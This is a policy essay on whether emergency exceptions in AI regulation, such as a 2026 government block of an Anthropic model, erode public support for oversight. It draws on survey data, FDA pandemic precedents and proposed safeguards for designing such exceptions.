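Agreement between parties can disappear quickly in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. In surveys that Baxter-King and colleagues cite, 89 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings in March 2020. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher. Anyone relying on the March surveys could easily have concluded that support for public health measures did not depend on party.

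An emergency exception creates many of the conditions people need to take cues from their party. It turns an abstract policy into a single decision, often one that a president or cabinet secretary defends and opponents attack on the same day. People who had never thought about AI testing can then choose a side.

Many Republicans could still be persuaded on AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI and another 42 percent were unsure. Those who like the president but have no firm opinion of his AI policy are the most likely to take a cue from him.

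By contrast, the polls from the June block showed little partisan division over government authority. This was despite the government having imposed a real restricting exception, and Trump's administration being openly at odds with a company that Democrats had strongly supported in March. Verasight found that 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies. More people in both parties trusted the government than Anthropic to judge whether the model was safe, but the gap was wider among Republicans, at 38 percent to 9.

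Bipartisan agreement on rules also continued after the block. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI. In September, large majorities in both parties still put safety ahead of innovation.

Neither party had clearly established an advantage on AI by then. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. If voters cannot easily tell which party favors regulation, cues from either party influence them less.

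But the June dispute was a mild test. Fifty-six percent of Verasight's respondents said they did not know enough about it to say whom they trusted. Only 9 percent of those who had heard of any AI tool had used Anthropic's Claude in the previous month, so few people lost a product they relied on. The block also ended within three weeks, whereas pandemic restrictions closed schools and workplaces for months. The June polls show that an exception need not divide the parties, but a longer or more disruptive one still might.

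The party cues in June also conflicted. A Republican administration was restricting an AI company, but Democrats favor strict AI rules more than Republicans do. Democrats who disliked Trump could still approve of the block, and Republicans who liked him could object to the interference with business.

If Trump released a powerful model early to stay ahead of China, partisanship and policy preferences would push voters in the same direction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries. Democrats' distrust of the president and preference for stricter rules would both give them reason to object. Republicans would likewise have both partisan and policy reasons to object if a Democratic governor of California used a new emergency power to shut a model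 down. Either decision would probably split the parties more than the June block did, even if it were based on better evidence.

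## Whether distrust of a regulator weakens support for oversight

The fear that emergency exceptions will undermine AI oversight depends on a chain of five premises:

1. An emergency exception lowers trust in the product it covers.
2. Some of that loss passes to the agency that made the exception.
3. The loss outlasts the emergency.
4. People who distrust the agency become less willing to have the industry regulated at all.
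5. What holds for medicines also holds for AI.

The vaccine experiments support the first premise, at least for exceptions that relax rules, because an emergency label made people somewhat less willing to take a vaccine. The second premise has little evidence. People can doubt a product without doubting the agency, and from 2019 to 2021 the FDA's job rating fell less than the average rating of other federal agencies. As for the third premise, the CDC's loss of trust lasted for years, but it had many possible causes, and the CDC issues no emergency authorizations. The second and third premises are neither proven nor refuted, because no survey followed the same people from before an authorization to long after it.

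The fourth premise is plausible, since people seldom want to give power to officials they distrust, but support for oversight also depends on how much people trust the industry being regulated. A town that suspects its restaurant inspector of accepting free lunches may still want inspections if residents distrust the restaurants.

### Why distrustful people may want more regulation

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues found that the countries where people trust each other least tend to regulate business most. They built a model to explain why people would ask for more government even when they know it is corrupt.

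People in the model are either civic or uncivic. Anyone can start a business, which produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A civic owner harms nobody. An uncivic owner does damage, such as pollution, that costs society an amount *e*, which is more than 1/2. If α is the share of civic people and nobody regulates, society's average gain is

A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e.

The first term is the average output of a business and the second is the damage.

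People can instead vote to make owners get a permit. Officials cannot tell which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone away, while an uncivic one sells permits, and the most profitable bribe is 1/2. Civic applicants refuse to pay. Uncivic ones pay only if their business will produce more than 1/2. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic applicant with a productive business meets an uncivic official, and the average gain is

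R = ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e),

where 3/4 is the average output of the businesses that can afford the bribe.

Suppose *e* is 0.8. In a society where everyone is uncivic, the average result is −0.3 without regulation and −0.025 with it. The officials are corrupt, but the bribes they demand keep out the less productive half of the uncivic businesses. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." In a society where everyone is civic, the average result is 0.5 without regulation and 0 with it. Regulation gives the better result when fewer than about 36 percent of people are civic.

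People in the uncivic society would like even more control, because a total ban on new businesses would raise the result to 0. If *e* were below 3/4, the businesses that paid bribes would do more good than harm on average, and people would have no reason to want stricter rules. In the model, therefore, people demand more regulation from a corrupt government only when they think the industry does a lot of damage.

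The main data come from the World Values Survey, which asks people whether most others can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". Across up to 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The relationship did not hold among poor countries alone. The correlation also cannot show whether distrust leads to regulation or regulation to distrust. Aghion and colleagues think both happen, because regulation in their model makes dishonesty profitable.

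Studies of distrust in government are more useful here than studies of distrust in other people. In a 2006 survey of 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries, those who distrusted the government or the courts were more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and whether the person's household was living better than in 1989.

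Changes over time show the same pattern. Between 1990 and 2000, the probability that a person in a post-communist country distrusted civil servants rose by 12 percentage points, and the probability that they preferred government to private ownership of business rose by 35 points. People evidently wanted the state to run more of the economy while trusting its employees less. The decade's economic collapse could also explain the shift, though unemployment, inequality and changes in output were much weaker predictors of it.

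Russians in the 1990s could remember a state that controlled prices and owned factories, but Americans have no comparable memory of AI regulation, so the size of these effects can't be used to estimate effects for AI. The model's central comparison between regulators and companies still applies. A person who loses trust in an AI agency has a reason to give up on oversight only if the companies now seem safer than the agency.

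### Trust in government and in AI companies

More Americans trusted the government than AI companies on safety in a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, taken while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026. Thirty percent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 percent did not know enough about the dispute to say. In safety disputes generally, 49 percent would give the government the final say and 15 percent would give it to the companies. Forty-three percent thought that companies propose AI regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 percent thought they do so mainly to protect the public.

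In the same survey, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk, but only 30 percent trusted the government more on Fable 5. At least 51 percent therefore supported the power without saying they trusted the government more on that model. Most of this group had no view of the dispute, so they did not necessarily distrust the government. Still, they did not need to trust officials on a particular case to support giving them power over such cases. Similarly, support for school vaccination requirements hardly changed while trust in the CDC's advice fell sharply.

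An international study found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI "requires regulation" was 5.28 out of 7 overall and 5.40 in the United States, on a scale starting at 1. People with little trust in their national government agreed about as much as people with a lot of trust, after controlling for age, education, perceived risk and other characteristics. A sample this large would very likely have revealed a strong link.

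The respondents also compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points more likely if it came from governments and about 3 points more likely if it applied internationally.

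People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned that comparison, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, distrust changes whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms. The researchers link this preference to earlier findings that people turn to private alternatives where the state seems poorly equipped to govern complex technologies.

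### What else an exception changes

A 2023 American survey gives some support to the fourth premise. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 1,099 adults who rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. The respondents also said how much they supported slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans.

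At first sight, trust in governments went with *less* support for slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. But people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI (0.62), and those two kinds of trust went with opposition to a slowdown. When the researchers held them constant, the link with trust in governments became slightly positive, at 0.09. Adding up the direct link and the two indirect ones roughly reproduces the original correlation:

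0.09 + 0.68 × (−0.21) + 0.62 × (−0.38) ≈ −0.29.

Here −0.21 and −0.38 are the links that trust in companies and trust in AI have with support for a slowdown.

If an exception damages trust in the government and changes nothing else, the relevant figure is 0.09, which is small. A fall in trust of one standard deviation (1.77 points on a seven-point scale) would go with a fall in support of about 0.14 points on another seven-point scale.

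Bullock and colleagues found a stronger link, 0.23, with an index that added two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That index partly measures whether people think regulation can work, and someone who expects companies to ignore the rules has less reason to want them. An exception that makes an agency look powerless may therefore reduce support for oversight more than one that makes it look heavy-handed.

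Support for a slowdown was more closely linked to perceived risk than to either kind of trust. The survey measured perceived risk with four statements about harm to the respondent, harm to Americans, harm to future generations, and human extinction. The link with support was 0.51 for perceived risk and 0.08 for trust in governments in the same calculation. An emergency exception also signals that something dangerous is happening, so it can change people's fears as well as their trust.

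The table below gives rough estimates of how changes in belief would affect support for slowing AI down. Each belief that changes moves by half a standard deviation, and the last column adds up the predicted effects.

| What people conclude | Trust in government | Trust in companies and in AI | Perceived risk | Change in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials behaved badly | Falls | Same | Same | −0.04 |
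| Officials rushed out a dangerous model | Falls | Falls | Rises | +0.36 |
| Officials blocked a harmless model | Falls | Rises | Falls | −0.44 |

Trust in government falls by the same amount in every row, but support for a slowdown barely changes in the first row, rises in the second and falls in the third. The sizes of the changes are invented, and the calculation treats correlations from one survey as causes. Support for slowing AI down is also only a rough measure of support for oversight. Even so, the fourth premise looks most plausible after a false alarm, when people conclude that the agency was wrong and the danger was exaggerated.

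### How firm the support is

Some of the support for AI oversight in polls is probably shallow. Verasight's question about blocking risky systems had no "not sure" option. On questions in the same survey that did, 35 percent were unsure who should have the final say and 33 percent were unsure about companies' motives. Forty-nine percent said the government should have the final say. If everyone who was unsure had joined them, the total would have been 84 percent, close to the 81 percent who supported the blocking power, so many of those supporters may have had no settled opinion.

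The question's wording also encouraged support. Respondents considered a system that "is found to pose a risk", so they did not have to ask who had found the risk or how good the evidence was, which were the contested points in June. The question also mentioned no drawbacks. Sixty-five percent of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, and some of them might have answered differently if the question had asked them to weigh that concern against the risk.

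Americans are also much surer that they want oversight than they are about who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the research organization RAND ran in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 48 percent of respondents answered 10 out of 10, and 78 percent answered 6 or more. But when they were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, their most common answer was "none of the above".

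Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion. Some respondents may instead have distrusted every institution on the list. Others may have wanted a nonprofit organization, which the first question mentioned as a possible overseer but the second did not offer. A person could also think nobody should operate such powerful AI and still want somebody to watch those who do, so the answer does not show that people distrust every possible regulator.

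Multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business were the most popular institutions on the list, with more support than the US government or private firms alone. People who cared more about monitoring were also more willing to name an institution. Each extra point in how important they rated monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent and the US government by about 12 percent, but lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9 percent.

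Support also looks weaker when a question describes the government forcing a company to do something. In Morning Consult's February poll, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 45 percent of adults opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35 percent supported it, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Forty-seven percent said penalizing Anthropic was overreach, and 29 percent said it was necessary for national security. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the use of Anthropic's models, so many who opposed the government's actions may have been defending safety rules that they thought the company was enforcing better than the government.

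People with loosely held opinions are easier to persuade in either direction. Party leaders could do much of the persuading, because the parties differ little over general rules for AI but sharply over named politicians.

### How a frontier model differs from a drug

The fifth premise treats medicines and AI as alike. Daniel Carpenter, who helped survey trust in the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They discuss approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard and the government uses the results to decide whether to license the product. They conclude that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier models because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many parties build, adapt and deploy a model. They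 also think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

AI products are hard to define, which affects public trust as well as law. A tablet stays the same after the FDA authorizes it, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, and other companies can retrain it or connect it to software that lets it send emails and run programs. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 before the government lifted its export controls. Some people could reasonably think that officials had cleared the same model they had blocked, and so had been wrong to block it. Others could think that officials had blocked a dangerous product and cleared a safer one.

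Uncertainty about harm makes such disagreements hard to settle. Drug researchers can count how many patients recover and how many have a particular side effect. A British trial showed within months that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospitalized COVID-19 patients, so people who had argued about the FDA's authorization could find out who was right. No trial can show what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online in June 2026. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but not whether a particular criminal would have used it that month.

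Without an answer of that kind, people have little reason to revise their first impressions. A loss of trust might therefore last longer after an AI exception than after a medical one, which would make the third premise more plausible for AI. Undeserved trust might also last longer, because an agency that blocked a harmless model may never have to admit its mistake.

Health regulators also depend on the public more directly than AI regulators do, because a vaccination program needs millions of people to turn up, while an order to take a model offline needs only one company to obey. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), and the block did not depend on public trust in the government to take effect. Studies of vaccine refusal therefore cannot show how much public distrust would damage AI oversight.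 Since nobody can refuse a released model as they can a shot, the damage would have to come through politics and the companies.

### What distrust does to AI oversight

It is hard to object to an emergency exception by voting, because voters don't elect the head of an AI agency and few choose a president or a member of Congress for their position on model testing. Distrust is more likely to affect legislation through the experts, companies and campaigners who pay attention between elections.

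Most critics of the June order wanted a better regulator. The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress both wanted Congress to write clearer law. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency that can deal closely with companies. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, thought government should have the authority even though it currently lacks the ability. All of them doubted the existing arrangement, but none concluded that AI should go unregulated. However, people who write about AI policy for a living are not typical of the public, and several of these critics already wanted more regulation before June.

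Companies can weaken oversight even if nobody's opinion of it changes. In the United States, government testers see most unreleased models only because developers agree to share them. A developer that expects an arbitrary decision has reasons to hand models over late, have lawyers check every answer, and keep quiet about problems it could fix privately. Axios reports that Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent because he already knew about Mythos through large banks that planned to use it. After seeing what that warning led to, another company might hesitate to tell officials about a flaw in its own model.

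No public evidence shows that companies have become less open since June, and several signed new voluntary commitments in the fall. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described relations between Anthropic and the administration on 1 July as a "fragile truce". A company that resisted might also have public support. In the February poll, 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products even if the government disagrees.

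People who distrust one authority can also turn to another, such as the states, the courts, Congress or the European Union. Toner called the AI laws of New York, California and Illinois a good first step. In 2025, Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted their own government. RAND's respondents liked multinational partnerships, but the Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

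A person who asks California to act because Washington seems untrustworthy still supports oversight, but the federal agency may lose money, staff and legal powers. This happened in offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Investigators had already found that employees of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw the industry, had accepted gifts from oil companies. The Obama administration broke up the agency and divided its work among new ones, and drilling remained regulated.

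### Early releases and blocks

The evidence from medicine is most useful for exceptions that relax the rules, because the FDA's emergency authorizations also let products out early. If an AI agency cleared a model after five days instead of 90, some people would probably trust the model less, as they did with vaccines. The argument that this distrust would weaken support for oversight is less convincing. If nothing went wrong, most people would soon forget how long the review had taken. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the agency's reputation would suffer, but people would also have new reasons to fear AI and distrust its developers. Both the economic model by Aghion and colleagues and the 2023 survey results suggest that these people would want more regulation, perhaps from a different agency.

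Exceptions that restrict a model are a greater danger to support for oversight. Customers notice at once when a model disappears, but nobody notices an attack that the block prevented, so a block that worked can look like one that was unnecessary. People who decide it was unnecessary have reason to think better of the company and worry less about the danger, and they may begin to doubt that the industry needs an overseer.

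The June block did not visibly weaken support for oversight, but it was short and few people used the affected models. Three disputed blocks in a row may do a lot of harm even if one does little. No survey has tested this, and health regulators offer no close parallel. The nearest is probably the CDC's pandemic restrictions, but their effect on the agency's ratings is unclear.

The two kinds of exception also create different opponents. An early release pleases the developer and spreads the risk over millions of people, few of whom will organize against it. A block gives a rich company and its business customers a strong reason to fight the agency. Calls from a few technology leaders reportedly stopped the May order, which suggests how much influence they can have. If an agency blocks a popular model, Congress could therefore take away some of its powers even if most of the public still wanted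 it to have them.

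## How to design an exception that keeps public trust

On 6 October 2020, six weeks after authorizing convalescent plasma, the FDA published the evidence it expected before authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine. No company had results from a large trial yet, so the agency could hardly have tailored the standard to a favored product. It also planned to have outside advisers discuss each vaccine in a public meeting.

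A regulator can build seven safeguards into any emergency exception: a published trigger, a named decision-maker outside the political office, a stated minimum of evidence, outside advisers who meet in public, disclosure of data and dissent, an expiry date, and a review afterwards. Nobody has tested how the whole set affects trust. Researchers have run good experiments on disclosure, but the case for triggers and expiry dates rests mostly on argument and experience.

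### The FDA's vaccine rules of October 2020

The FDA asked for much more than the law required for an emergency authorization. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), it asked for two months of follow-up and at least one large, well-designed trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". According to KUNC's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, because without them a trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented severe illness. PharmTech's *Industry backs clear FDA standards COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) adds that the agency expected safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people.

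The White House had resisted the FDA's vaccine guidance for weeks. The New York Times (2020) reported that President Trump, chief of staff Mark Meadows and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, had called FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn directly to urge faster authorizations. The FDA got around the delay by putting its criteria in the briefing papers for a 22 October advisory meeting. The White House approved the guidance shortly afterward, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. KUNC reports that two unnamed administration officials denied that anyone had blocked it.

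The follow-up requirement made an authorization before the election on 3 November very unlikely, as CBS News reported in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. That removed one reason to suspect that Trump would rush out a vaccine to win votes, but it also delayed authorization. Pfizer announced strong results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, after collecting the required two months of safety data. The FDA's advisers discussed the vaccine on 10 December, eight days after Britain authorized it. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in those weeks, though scarce supplies would have limited the benefit of starting earlier.

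The timing offers little evidence that these measures caused the recovery in vaccine intentions that fall. Willingness was still low in Morning Consult's polls about a week after the FDA published its criteria. By Pew's November survey, the trial results and the election had given people other reasons to change their minds. Most people had probably never heard of the guidance.

But the polls cannot show what would have happened without it. Vaccine scientists had spent the summer warning that the FDA might cut corners, and a weak standard in October would have given them reason to continue. Krause and Gruber, both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, predicted in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were. They had an interest in the policy, but the German experiment somewhat supports their prediction, since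 people who read about a more thorough procedure were more willing to be vaccinated.

### Trigger, decision-maker and minimum evidence

Officials will find it harder to invent an emergency if the regulator has published what counts as one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes similar policies among AI developers, in which a company announces which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a release. A regulator could likewise define an emergency by a measurable event, such as a cyberattack that disrupts care at a set number of hospitals.

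No list of emergencies covers every danger, and an attacker who reads it may stay just below its thresholds. A law could let the agency act on an unlisted threat, but for only two or three days. The agency also has to hear about the event quickly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, which is a long time for a hospital that cannot open its patients' records.

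Naming a decision-maker is not enough to keep politicians out of the decision, as the calls to Hahn show. The president can dismiss the FDA commissioner. A career scientist with a fixed term would be harder to pressure, especially if the agency had to publish every contact from politicians and companies about the decision. Americans have more confidence in health agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders, but that does not prove they would trust a decision more if a career scientist made it. The arrangement also weakens democratic control, because voters cannot remove a scientist who badly mishandles an emergency.

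Participants at an October 2021 workshop on emergency authorization disagreed about how much evidence to require. The National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) summarizes the discussion among FDA officials, critics and foreign regulators. The participants spoke from experience of the process and presented no experiments on public trust.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner, asked whether treatments needed a minimum standard, given the criticism over hydroxychloroquine. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, replied that patients had been dying in hospitals with no other therapy in sight. Peter Lurie, of the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, wanted clearer and stronger standards. He argued that flexibility invites political pressure and that, as far as outsiders could tell, the FDA had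 used it only to allow products onto the market, though he acknowledged that outsiders did not know what the agency had turned down.

A strict minimum standard of evidence would probably have stopped the hydroxychloroquine authorization, but it could also delay a drug that works. In *Agents of Bioshield*, Perryman (2021) would have Congress change the standard for vaccines but not for drugs, and would require the FDA to publish guidance as soon as practicable after an emergency begins. Companies might welcome that guidance. Julie Gerberding of the drug company Merck told a workshop that the vaccine guidelines had reduced uncertainty and helped industry move faster.

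### Public advice and open disagreement

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, told the workshop that sharing data with advisory committees protects the agency from interference. If the advisers speak first and in public, a politician who wants a different answer has to overrule them openly.

The FDA's October meeting was not about any particular vaccine. Slides from the FDA (2020) list a session on vaccine confidence and an open public hearing. The agency then held separate meetings on individual vaccines, which it had planned to do, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases*. On 10 December the advisers backed Pfizer's vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. Some who voted no objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, so viewers could see that the disagreement was partly about who should get the vaccine.

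Asking for advice in public can also backfire. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted that the evidence showed it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. An agency that publicly ignores its advisers may lose more trust than one that never asked for advice, though nobody seems to have tested this.

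Publishing dissent is also risky, because people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, according to research reviews cited by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Lurie still thought it would be wrong to hide normal scientific disagreement so that government could speak with one voice. A regulator can reduce the risk by explaining what the dissenters disagree about. For example, "Four advisers would have excluded people under 18" is less alarming than "advisers split over vaccine".

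### Openness about drawbacks

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran the most direct test of disclosure, in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Participants read different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were vaguely reassuring, calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" and its side effects "acceptable". Others gave plain information, which was sometimes unfavorable, such as that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

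Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that plain facts raised support for a vaccine when they were neutral or positive and lowered it when they were negative. Vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, reduced confidence in the health authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories, while openness about drawbacks raised trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that the negative facts reduced willingness to be vaccinated barely more than the vague message did. These results suggest that a regulator gains little by being vague about bad news, though they cover only a hypothetical vaccine and people's responses in the minutes after reading the message.

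Two British experiments tested what happens when the news gets worse. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60 percent effective and would let the government lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40 percent.

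The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, and both lost trust after the bad news. The group that had heard the confident version lost about a third of a standard deviation more (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56). The figure of 40 percent lay outside the range in the cautious announcement, so admitting uncertainty gave some protection even though the estimate was wrong. Because the announcements differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promise limited the loss of trust.

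In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues tested the effect of the range alone by giving 2,165 British adults an estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, with or without a range around it. The range did not lower willingness to be vaccinated. When an update then put effectiveness at the bottom of the range, people who had seen the range remained more willing than those who had seen a single number. For safety, the benefit was similar but not quite statistically significant. The researchers measured willingness and beliefs about the vaccine, so their results do not show that a range protects trust in government.

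Stressing uncertainty does harm when the evidence is clear. In 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, replacing the scientific consensus with an emphasis on doubt. Robert Böhm and colleagues showed versions of the text to nearly 3,000 Americans (University of Copenhagen, 2026). The new version made people less willing to vaccinate (*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, 2026), and the effect was similar regardless of which party they supported (CIDRAP, *Words matter*). An AI agency should therefore say plainly what it knows and give a range when its test results are uncertain.

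Leaving out information may also alienate the people a regulator most needs to persuade. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans. Almost 35 percent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and 61 percent of that group felt key information was missing. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiments because people who already doubted the vaccine may have been looking for something to blame.

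Commercial secrecy is often the main obstacle to disclosure. Cavazzoni said the FDA sometimes published its reviews late because it first had to negotiate with companies over what to withhold. She wanted the agency to have broader powers to release information, including about applications it had declined. Perryman would require the FDA to cite its evidence in each authorization letter and release the underlying data. But a company may be less willing to share data early if its competitors will soon read them.

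### Expiry dates and later reviews

Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told the workshop that some emergency authorizations from earlier emergencies were still in force in 2021. An expiry date makes officials justify the exception again. It can also take a useful product away from people who depend on it, so the rules need a way to extend the authorization or move the product into ordinary review. Whether an expiry date changes public trust is unknown.

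The evidence for later review is better. In the European survey on pesticides, monitoring after approval raised support for a procedure more than independent studies did. But someone has to collect the evidence that a later review needs. Nicole Lurie of CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, told the workshop that it was unclear who was responsible for this once a product had emergency authorization. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, noted that volunteers had withdrawn from vaccine trials after the FDA authorized the vaccines.

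Switzerland avoided having to explain an emergency vaccine to the public by speeding up its ordinary review. Its regulator cleared Pfizer's vaccine on 19 December 2020, eight days after the FDA. Jörg Schläpfer of the Swiss regulator said emergency authorization had never been an option for vaccines because the country had a history of strong reluctance toward vaccines. An AI agency could similarly write a five-day review track into its ordinary rules, if it kept enough testers on call to use it.

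### Second reviewers

In September 2020, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, announced a state panel to check any vaccine the FDA authorized. California set up another in October, and Oregon, Washington and Nevada joined it. The panels endorsed Pfizer's vaccine within days, so they caused little delay.

A New Yorker who distrusted Trump's FDA may have found the state's approval reassuring. But when Cuomo announced the panel, he told millions of people that they had reason to doubt the FDA. All five governors were Democrats, so some Republicans may have seen the panels as a partisan attack. No study separates these effects. In 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii went further and formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. People in those states could then receive conflicting official advice and have to choose whom to believe.

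For AI, the most obvious second reviewer is Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart and no stake in American elections.

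The institute's access, however, depends partly on the government whose decisions it would be checking. The White House could repeat its request after an unwelcome finding, and the institute might soften its conclusions to avoid that. Some Americans would also resent a foreign government's verdict. More Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States to regulate AI in 2025, so a European reviewer might reassure Democrats more than it would reassure Republicans.

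A second reviewer is less likely to look partisan if the law names it before the emergency, gives it the same data the regulator has, and requires it to publish its conclusion by a fixed date. In Slovakia and Finland, outside scientists raised a food agency's perceived legitimacy by endorsing its advice. Their disagreement might have lowered it, and a regulator takes the same risk when it invites a reviewer who is free to disagree.

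### A worked exception for hospitals

Suppose an AI agency must clear every frontier model before release, which normally takes 90 days. Twenty days into one review, criminals start locking hospitals out of their patient records through a flaw in widely used software. Hospitals want the model released within days because it can repair such flaws faster than any model on the market, but it might also help someone exploit them.

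The agency could use an exception like the one below. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Suspicion it answers | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger.** The agency may act only while a cyberattack is disrupting care at ten or more hospitals and no cleared model can repair the flaw in time. | Officials exaggerated the emergency. | How investigators traced the attackers |
| **Decision-maker.** The agency's chief scientist, who serves a fixed term, decides in writing. The agency publishes every contact about the decision from politicians or the developer. | The White House or the company gave the order. | Names of junior staff |
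| **Evidence.** Testers first finish the tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and the model passes them. It also repairs the flaw in at least 18 of 20 trials on copies of hospital software. | Nobody checked the model. | The flaw and the test questions |
| **Scope.** Only security teams at affected hospitals may use the model, on the developer's servers and at cost price. | The company is using the crisis for an early launch. | Names of hospitals that are still vulnerable |
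| **Advisers.** Five outsiders with security clearances and no financial ties to AI companies give written opinions within 24 hours. They meet in public within ten days. | Insiders settled it among themselves. | Discussion of unrepaired flaws |
| **Disclosure.** On the day of release, the agency lists the tests it skipped, the model's known failures and any dissent. It publishes the results within 60 days. | The agency is hiding bad results. | Details that would still help an attacker |
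| **Expiry.** Permission ends after 14 days. The chief scientist may renew it once, if three of the five advisers agree. | The exception will become permanent. | Nothing |
| **Review.** An inspector who took no part in the decision reports within 90 days on whether the danger was real, whether the model helped and whether anyone misused it. | Officials will never admit a mistake. | A classified annex for Congress |

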